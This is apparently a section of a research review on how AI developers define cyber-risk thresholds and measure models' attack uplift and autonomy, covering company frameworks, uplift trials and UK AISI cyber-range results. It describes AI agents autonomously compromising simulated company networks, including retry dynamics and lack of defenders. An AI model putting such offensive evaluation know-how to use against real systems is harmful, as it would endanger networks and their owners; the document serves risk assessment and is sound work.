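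Meta uses "critical" here for a vulnerability whose exploitation would plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss, whatever its CVSS score. Heartbleed might have qualified even though its base score was 5.0 at the time. Many flaws with scores above 9 would not.

### The published cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026 and found two recurring types. One is crossed when a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other when a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. The companies' thresholds differ mostly in the details.

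| Threshold | Which attacker | How much help or autonomy | Against what target | With what harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not named | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | "Reasonably hardened" targets, for whole operations | Not named |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not named | Builds zero-day exploits with no human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | "Many hardened real world critical systems", or hardened targets | Not named |
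| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not named | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks | Not named | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not named | Substantially lowers the barrier to an attack, or its cost | Organisations with security typical of their kind | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not named | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days | Popular current software | As for Cyber 1 |
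| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not named | Runs long scams and extortion at scale | Individuals or organisations | As for Cyber 1 |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | "Meaningful uplift" | Includes critical infrastructure | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or expert with ample resources | "Meaningful uplift" in finding and exploiting major flaws, or new strategies for the expert | Hardened targets, for the expert | Not named |
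| Amazon | Moderate skill, such as undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | "Material uplift" in finding new, high-value flaws, plus automated exploitation | Not named | Not named |

Meta's wording comes from its April 2026 framework. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0, published in September 2025. Amazon's and Microsoft's date from February 2025, and Zhang found both policies still in force in April 2026.

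#### OpenAI

Each of OpenAI's levels has two alternative criteria joined by "or", so a model needs to meet only one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on an online forum, calls the High threshold vague and points out that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything. The wording may already cover this danger. High applies to a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, "including by" automating them, so automation appears to be an example, not a requirement.

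The same post describes the Critical threshold as extremely high. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but 16 months after publishing the definition, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical, but its top two levels are not clearly in order. To reach High, a model has to help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. To reach Critical, it only has to help a low-skilled person identify and exploit major vulnerabilities, and the definition doesn't mention what happens afterwards. Read literally, a model that can guide a beginner through finding and exploiting a serious flaw in a web server, but can't help them do any damage, would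 meet the definition of Critical but not High. Microsoft presumably intends a stricter reading, but evaluators would have to guess what it is.

#### Google DeepMind

The Forum classifies Google DeepMind's threshold as a capability threshold, but it reads more like a risk threshold without a number. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a model raises a state hacking unit's yearly chance of carrying out a $200 billion attack from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, it adds 0.005 × $200 billion, or $1 billion, of expected harm a year. A model that lets petty criminals commit 1,000 extra thefts a year of $1 million each adds the same amount. The wording leaves unclear whether $1 billion is "severe" and whether the two cases should count equally.

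Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, added earlier warning levels in some domains. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk before a model's capabilities become critical. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

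#### Meta

Meta's new framework made its Cyber 1 threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. The old version required the automated compromise of a company that followed best security practice, with every system fully patched. The new version requires only that the target have security typical of its kind of organisation, which is easier for a model to defeat and closer to what most attackers face. But it also requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which the old version did not. A model that could quietly break into any company might have crossed the old threshold, but Meta could argue that it falls short of the new one because the losses would be too small.

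Cyber 3 is unusual because it requires no software vulnerability. It covers scams in which a model might choose victims, win their trust over weeks and move the money. Vulnerability counts and exploit benchmarks do not measure a model's ability to do these things.

#### Amazon and the choice of baseline

Amazon's threshold is the closest to what bug hunters measure, since it covers new vulnerabilities and their exploitation and does not specify any further harm. It counts only uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, whereas Meta compares the cost of an attack with its cost without any frontier AI.

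The choice of baseline matters when several companies have similar models. Suppose one company releases a model that helps undergraduates find valuable zero-days, and a month later a second company finishes an equally good one. Both give a great deal of uplift compared with a world without such AI, but the second gives almost none compared with publicly available tools, which now include the first. Comparing with publicly available tools, as Amazon does, is the right way to judge what difference a single release makes. But if every company did this, attackers could become much more capable through a series of releases that each seemed harmless.

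### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic's May 2025 policy named cyber operations as a capability of concern, covering models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. The Forum still listed this among its members' thresholds in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Of its four thresholds, two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research and development.

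Anthropic says in general terms that it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, but it gives no reason specific to cyber. It describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic may think cyberattacks are unlikely to do that much damage, but it doesn't make this argument in the policy.

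Anthropic still treats cyberattacks as a serious risk. It has a separate compliance framework, written for a California law, that covers cyber offence and grades models in tiers. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed regulation that would make developers test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations. It also kept Mythos Preview from general release. But its main policy does not specify what level of hacking ability would make Anthropic change its plans.

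### Zero-days in the definitions

According to the Forum, nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. OpenAI's Critical level, Meta's Cyber 2 and Microsoft's High level all include zero-days, and Amazon's "new, high-value vulnerabilities" are much the same thing. Bug-finding results are therefore relevant to these thresholds by definition, whatever their weaknesses as a measure of danger. If a company announces that its model has found thousands of unknown flaws, that is part of the evidence that the model is approaching a threshold.

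A vulnerability count addresses only some of the conditions in each threshold definition. Amazon's threshold requires that a moderately skilled person could find the vulnerabilities. The thousands of flaws found in Project Glasswing don't show this, because security professionals ran many of the searches. Meta's Cyber 2 scenario covers only vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, on average. Companies seldom publish such estimates, and a flaw's age is a poor substitute. A bug can survive for 25 years because nobody looked at that part of the code, even though an expert might have found it in an afternoon.

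OpenAI's Critical level requires working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. Read literally, this would exclude a model that exploited only the most severe flaws, which can't be what OpenAI means. It probably wants to exclude models that can exploit only minor flaws. The level also requires exploits in "many" systems, which a count of flaws doesn't measure. A model that exploits 20 new flaws in one browser has the same count as a model that exploits one new flaw in each of 20 systems, but it has shown less breadth.

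These thresholds also depend on the definition of a zero-day, which is disputed. Under the loosest definition, a model may be credited with finding a zero-day when it has only reproduced an existing description of it.

### Undefined words and missing numbers

Critics most often complain that important terms are undefined. The Forum, whose members wrote most of these policies, largely agrees. It acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" uplift, which makes companies harder to compare. It also finds little agreement on the best security practices, so a "hardened" target at one company may be an ordinary one at another. These admissions are fairly strong evidence because an industry body has little incentive to exaggerate such problems.

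Stelling and colleagues reached similar conclusions from outside the industry. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on whether they set numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. No company stated the maximum risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

The researchers graded what the policies contain, not how well companies behave, against a deliberately high standard borrowed from industries with decades of practice. A company could therefore score well for stating a threshold that was far too high. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, discloses in it that it helped G42 write its policy, which came third. Anthropic and Meta have since replaced the versions that the researchers graded. Still, the best practices already in use would together have earned 54 percent,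 so companies could score much higher without inventing anything new.

Developers can reasonably reply that security changes too fast for fixed definitions. A defence considered excellent today may be standard in two years, and models can saturate a benchmark within months. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 when it stopped committing to particular tests in advance, arguing that such tests could miss new risks or trigger an alarm too early.

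Thresholds that include numbers can still be vague. Magic, a small AI developer, has one of the most specific thresholds. It describes a talented computer science undergraduate who has a "substantial" chance of breaking critical infrastructure after spending three months and $1 million on computing. Evaluators can design a test around this person, but they still have to decide whether a 10 percent chance is substantial.

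A company can also delete a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds, and the final policy, published in August, left them out. Whatever xAI's reasons, outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had been specific.

A company could define its thresholds in words and, before each round of testing, publish the results that would count as crossing them. It could then replace a cut-off that was out of date, and anyone could see the change. Meta's framework comes closest to this approach.

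### Missing attackers

The Forum observes that most cyber thresholds concern attackers with little skill. It adds that the policies generally don't discuss how the most skilled and best-funded groups, many of them working for states, might use a model, even though these groups may be the most capable of causing great harm.

There are arguments for leaving out expert and state attackers. Experts already have most of the skills a model could offer, so they may gain less from it, and international norms may restrain states more. There are also far more beginners. But a small gain can matter a great deal when an attacker is already close to causing a disaster. In the expected-harm example above, raising one state unit's chance of success by half a percentage point was as bad as 1,000 extra thefts by petty criminals.

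Some thresholds cover expert attackers. Microsoft's Critical level explicitly includes them, and OpenAI's levels don't specify an attacker, so they apply to everyone. Thresholds based on autonomy also apply to everyone, because both experts and beginners can use a model that can carry out an attack alone. Meta says it considered both state and non-state attackers, though its cyber scenarios don't specify either.

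Even when a policy describes attackers, a vague description makes it hard to design a test. Zhang examined the same twelve companies and found that five did not describe cyber attackers at all, while others used labels such as "low-skilled" without explaining them. A lone beginner might be able to make five attempts at a target and a state agency 100, so a model that succeeds once in 50 tries is nearly useless to the beginner but quite valuable to the agency. An evaluator who doesn't know which attacker the company has in mind can't choose the number of attempts.

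### Companies as their own judges

The company that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold has also spent a great deal of money on that model. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either of them can approve release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve policies did not provide for internal audits and none included a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

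Companies have some advantages in judging their own models, because they have full access to them, including versions without safeguards, and know how they were trained. Anthropic has also promised outside review in some cases, by people with no financial interest in the company. This review is required if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Otherwise it is required only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it, so a model whose only dangerous capability was hacking would not automatically trigger a review. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

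California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework. This check is limited because, to win a case over a cyber threshold, the state would have to show that the developer had crossed a threshold it had defined itself with words like "meaningful" and "sufficient".

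## Uplift: how much a model adds to an attacker's ability

A company that promises to act when a model gives attackers "meaningful uplift" has to compare how often attackers succeed with the model and how often they succeed with the best alternative available to them. Evaluators can express the comparison as the difference between the two success rates or as their ratio. These two measures can rank the same cases in opposite orders.

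| Target | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended bank | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6 |
| Clinic with old software | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

The model helps more against the bank when uplift is measured as a ratio. But if attackers make 1,000 attempts on each kind of target, the model adds 50 successful attacks on banks and 200 on clinics. The difference is therefore a better guide to the number of extra victims when the attack is complete. The ratio is more informative for a single step of a longer attack, because the steps' chances of success multiply, as they did in the attack on the hospital.

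Ratios become unreliable when few people succeed without the model. If three of 50 people succeed with the model and one of 50 succeeds without it, the ratio is 3, but one more success in the second group would cut the ratio to 1.5. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio can't be calculated.

In NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest, which teams AI appeared to help most depended on the measure used. The organiser compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 percent. A press release republished by CIO Influence gives the top teams' solve rates as 27 percent with AI and 16 percent without. These ratios suggest that AI helps weaker teams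 most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on how much teams got done in the time. By that measure, elite teams achieved up to 4.1 times as much with AI, compared with 1.4 times across all teams.

In NeuroGrid, which its organiser, Hack The Box, calls the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind, teams chose whether to register as AI-assisted or human-only. Those that chose AI may have been more skilled or more committed to begin with, so the results can't show how much of the gap between the two groups was due to AI.

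### The person, the task and the baseline

The choice of baseline can determine whether evaluators find any uplift. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, cite an experiment in which an automated system researched its targets and sent them phishing emails. 54 percent of the targets clicked, compared with 12 percent for traditional phishing. Human experts did about as well as the system. The uplift was 42 percentage points for someone who would otherwise have sent generic emails and roughly zero for an expert, although the expert would have saved a lot of time.

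Most attackers have several alternatives to a new AI model. Suppose beginners complete a certain attack 10 percent of the time with a search engine, 25 percent with free attack tools, and 45 percent with an older AI model that anyone can download. If a new model raises the rate to 50 percent, its uplift is 40, 25 or 5 percentage points, depending on the baseline. The older model is the best alternative, so the new one adds 5 points. All three figures are correct, but a company could make the new model look alarming or harmless by publishing only one of them.

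Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies and found that control groups varied widely. Some studies allowed only basic internet search, while others gave participants access to human experts or other software. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, which affects any baseline that rises with each release, as Amazon's does. The interviewees wanted studies to state which tool or way of working the model replaces, so that readers can at least tell what a number means.

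Results also depend on who takes part. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used AI, because they wouldn't know how to get help from it. Six months of practice might change that. A "novice" in a hacking study can be new to hacking, new to AI or new to both, and these three groups could get very different results from the same model.

Biology studies show how much uplift depends on the task. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. In a laboratory trial with 153 novices, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. These percentages represent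 about four and five people, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The gap between computer tests and practice may be smaller in hacking, since hackers do most of their work at a computer.

### Controlled trials in cybersecurity

Few researchers have published controlled trials of uplift in hacking. Meta ran one in 2024 as part of its CyberSecEval 3 tests, but models have improved so much since then that it is now mainly of historical interest.

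The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a newer trial from RAND, a research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in security. They attempted three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish, and had up to eight hours. The AI group used leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

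In most comparisons, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many participants completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

An 18-point gain would matter a great deal, but the trial was too small to show whether it was real. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 20 points either way. The result would then be compatible with anything from no uplift to an uplift of more than 35 points. The difference in uplift between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of two comparisons.

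Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would make AI look less useful than it was.

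AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If so, AI may do more to increase the number of people who try hacking than to improve each person's chance of completing an attack.

Two features of the trial's design affect how its results apply to thresholds. The control group had no AI, so the trial estimated the total uplift from AI, which could be far more than one new model adds to those already available. The models also had safeguards. Half of the people using AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of those people had to follow up at least three times. An attacker might gain more from a model without safeguards, which is the version developers usually test.

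#### Studies without a control group

Several other studies come close to measuring uplift but lack the necessary comparison. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) lists uplift studies among its methods. But in the hacking test it describes, Amazon's own security teams tried to build malware and find vulnerabilities with the model's help, and no group attempted the same work without it. Without that second group, the test can't measure how much the model helped, though it can show that experts failed to get dangerous help.

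*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour university contest in which every participant had an AI assistant. The researchers also ran AI agents alone on the same challenges. The results can be used to compare people using AI with AI alone, but not with people working unaided.

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) studied how a novice learned to solve capture-the-flag tasks with an AI agent. The only novice was one of the two researchers, and she had about six years of experience in running and engineering computer systems. She solved four of five tasks from an Austrian competition. The comparison group was 29 people who had tried the competition's tasks and reported their results in a survey, which received between four and 18 answers per task.

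She was faster than average on some tasks but much slower on others. One took her seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8, partly because the agent couldn't use a standard tool properly. She gave up on another after ten hours and 20 attempts. About two-thirds of the survey respondents already used AI in their work in some way, so they weren't a clear "no AI" baseline.

The study usefully describes how AI can make an intimidating subject approachable. It can't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many tasks she would have solved without the agent. It is even weaker evidence about attacks, given the usual limits of capture-the-flag tasks. She had first practised on puzzles from another contest, and someone with no technical background might have struggled far more.

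### Slow, small and soon out of date

RAND's trial was already badly out of date as a description of current risk when it was published on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results from giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands by itself. Using models available in April, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so the times and costs may be slightly too favourable, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

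Other problems are common to most uplift studies. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Real criminals don't volunteer, so students or professionals stand in for them. Control participants can cheat by using a chatbot, which is much easier to get than an experimental drug in a clinical trial. A developer can also change the model partway through a study. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same model had started refusing more requests. The interviewee also worried about whether the tasks resembled real attacks, because uplift on unrealistic tasks wouldn't matter.

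Some of these problems have practical remedies. Developers can guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model. Researchers can lend the control group laptops that block AI websites, and they can score each step of a task, which reveals partial progress even when almost nobody finishes. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottleneck steps.

A *crossover* trial, in which each person works both with and without AI, can use fewer participants because differences in skill between people matter less. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this design to study how well freelance developers repair vulnerabilities, with a target of 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. However, people who use AI first may remember what they learned when they later work without it.

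All uplift results go out of date. A finding of little uplift can do so as soon as the next model is released, as RAND's did. A finding of large uplift should last longer, because later models will probably help at least as much unless their safeguards improve.

An old trial can also make newer, cheaper tests more informative. The agents' success in June meant more because RAND already knew that people using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges. Without the trial, readers might reasonably have thought the challenges were easy. Human trials are too slow to be the only check before each release, but occasional ones provide a human baseline for automated tests.

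### From test scores to estimated harm

Some questions are beyond any trial. Nobody can recruit a state's hacking unit and withhold AI from half of it, or test a model that doesn't exist yet. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give these reasons for estimating uplift with a risk model instead. Their report for SaferAI covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculate:

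expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success again combines the chances of the separate steps.

Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 120, the attempts per attacker to 12, and the success rate to 3 percent, the harm rises to $21.6 million. The total more than doubles, although no factor grows by more than half. A trial that measured only the success rate would miss part of the increase. Errors also multiply, so if all four estimates are twice their true values, the result is 16 times the true value.

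| Input to SaferAI's models | Source |
|---|---|
| Harm without useful AI | Past incidents and published reports, with one expert reviewing each scenario |
| The AI model's ability | Scores on Cybench (40 capture-the-flag tasks) and BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities) |
| Effect of that ability on ransomware attacks against small companies | Nine cybersecurity experts |
| Effect of that ability in the other eight scenarios | A language model imitating five experts, with one human expert checking for implausible values |

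The effect of ability on each factor is the least supported part of the estimate, because no data connect a benchmark score to, say, the number of ransomware gangs. The nine experts instead imagined an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task and estimated how each factor would change. Each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible harms.

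With the best AI of October 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell in the other two, espionage by top state units and ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation generated by the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues also identify a statistical cause.

The estimated average for quantities such as damage is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline range runs from 0 to 100 and the most likely value is 10, the average is about 23. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, so the estimated harm more than halves. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so some of the apparent decreases probably don't reflect AI's effect on attackers.

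Murray and colleagues could compare Claude with the human experts only on ransomware against small companies. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. The experts' estimates of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. The experts were not necessarily right, since one of them gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it.

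The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt, which would both tend to make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The models are more useful for locating disagreements. If two experts disagree about the danger of an AI system, researchers can use the calculation to see whether the dispute is about the number of attackers or the attackers' chance of success, and then look for evidence on that point.

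SaferAI's calculation is a simple *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by probabilities. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed using such networks to judge how close AI is to a risk threshold, with phishing as their worked case. Their experiment's click rates illustrate the idea. Suppose analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that a criminal group has a tool as good as the one in the experiment. The chance that a target clicks is then 0.5 × 54 + 0.5 × 12, or 33 percent. If new evidence leads the analysts to raise their estimate to 90 percent, the chance of a click rises to about 50 percent, and the probabilities of any variables that depend on it are updated too.

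The proposed inputs include benchmark scores, tests by simulated attackers, incident data and expert opinion. Data are often scarce, and expert judgement fills the gaps. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that experts often disagree about how severe these threats are, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to increase sales. Checking a finished network would also be difficult, because there are no objective data on when AI risk becomes intolerable. The proposal offers a way to organise evidence and keep it up to date, but it doesn't set a threshold. Society would still have to decide what probability of harm is too high, even if the estimate of that probability were perfect.

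### Uplift without new vulnerabilities

Finding vulnerabilities plays a small part in most of SaferAI's scenarios. Only the two ransomware scenarios specify that attackers get in by exploiting software exposed to the internet. Others involve phishing, stolen passwords or flooding a website with traffic. The largest estimated increase from 2025 AI was in phishing by amateurs, where a model can help by researching victims and writing convincing emails.

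Conversely, a tool can find many vulnerabilities and still give an attacker little uplift. Suppose a state's hacking unit already has ten working exploits for a popular web server, and a new tool finds 200 more vulnerabilities in it. The unit needs only one working exploit to break in, so its chance of success hardly changes until the server's maintainers fix the flaws that its existing exploits use.

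A beginner may gain much more from help with a publicly known flaw. According to Sperisen and colleagues, unskilled attackers used to need code prepared by better programmers to exploit even known vulnerabilities, but Claude Code can now write and run such code on request. They think it is reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon.

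## Autonomy: how much of an attack a model completes alone

The clearest way to describe a model's *autonomy* is to list what a person still supplies. In an attack, this is mainly the goal, the target, access to the target's network, and corrections along the way. For example, a novice who asks Claude Code to exploit a known flaw still has to choose a target, connect the agent to it, and step in if the agent gets stuck.

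Suppose a gang wants to hold a hospital's records for ransom. If their model has little autonomy, the gang's members type every command themselves and ask the model what to try next. If it has a lot, they only have to name the hospital. Most tests fall between these extremes. When people correct the model during a test, it matters who could have made the corrections as well as how many there were. RAND's researchers, for example, got Claude Code past a stuck process, which takes far less skill than telling it which flaw to try.

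Autonomy also affects how many attacks one person can run. Someone can supervise six attacks at once if each needs ten minutes of attention every hour, but if the attacks need no attention, the main limit is the computing budget. This is a good reason for thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level to single out what a model can do without human intervention.

### Why a chain is harder than its steps

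Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, it has about a 36 percent chance of completing the whole attack (0.95²⁰). That chance falls to 12 percent if the model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and rises to 82 percent at 99 percent per step. A gain of a few percentage points on single-task tests can therefore turn a model that usually fails at whole attacks into one that usually succeeds.

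Real agents can often retry. With two independent tries at each step, the failure rate per step falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 36 to about 95 percent. But a second try is seldom fully independent of the first. A model that lacks a necessary skill will probably fail the tenth attempt for the same reason it failed the first. Mistakes can also affect later steps, as when a wrong conclusion at step 3 causes step 12 to fail. On the other hand, a network may offer several routes to the same place, so one failed step doesn't always end the attack.

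A model can also retry freely only if nobody is watching. If security staff removed the intruder after the first failed attempt, the chance of completing the attack would fall from 95 percent back to 36 percent. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can therefore give an estimate that is too low or too high, so evaluators need to test whole attacks to learn how often they succeed.

The AI security company Irregular has built such tests. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. This is odd, because a test that hides a model's failures would more naturally overstate the risk.

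In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once, but its average success rate on complete scenarios was 59 percent. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a task counted as solved if Astra succeeded in just one of several attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27 percent on the same scenarios.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute often has only a short time to test a model before release, so it focused early on automated tests, starting with capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

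Even expert-level tasks test skills in isolation, so AISI also built cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

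AISI gave each model up to 100 million *tokens* (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. No current model can work with that many at once, so in such long runs, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary.

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not solved |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
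| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts were full completions, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged only about 18 steps, not far ahead of Opus 4.6. The main difference was that Mythos Preview sometimes got past the point where both models usually stopped.

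This pattern suggests the steps were not equally hard. If they had been, and one failure ended an attempt, a model that finished three times in ten would have averaged about 12 steps in its unfinished attempts. The actual average of about 18 suggests that a few later steps were hard or that some attempts ran out of tokens, though ten attempts are too few to be sure. The token limit mattered, since Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. An unfinished attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model could not finish.

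Cooling Tower has the same problem in another form. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of the range that resemble an ordinary office network. Its failure is almost no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, which was never tested.

#### Two versions of one model

The two versions of Mythos Preview are *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the earlier one completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and the later one in six of ten. Two equally good versions would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time, so this result alone could easily be luck. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement much more likely.

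Anthropic gave its partners the later version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so AISI's April figures probably understated the capabilities of the model some organisations were already using. A company could similarly underestimate a model against a capability threshold if it tested an early checkpoint that fell just short and then released a later one.

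#### What the ranges left out

AISI acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies often use. Models began with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so they could keep retrying. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that these tests did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

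The ranges are also shorter than some real operations. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a complete offensive operation can take an expert weeks or months, while AISI estimates 20 hours for The Last Ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in, so any route the models found was unintended.

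| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of its median time and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how fast human attackers would have been.

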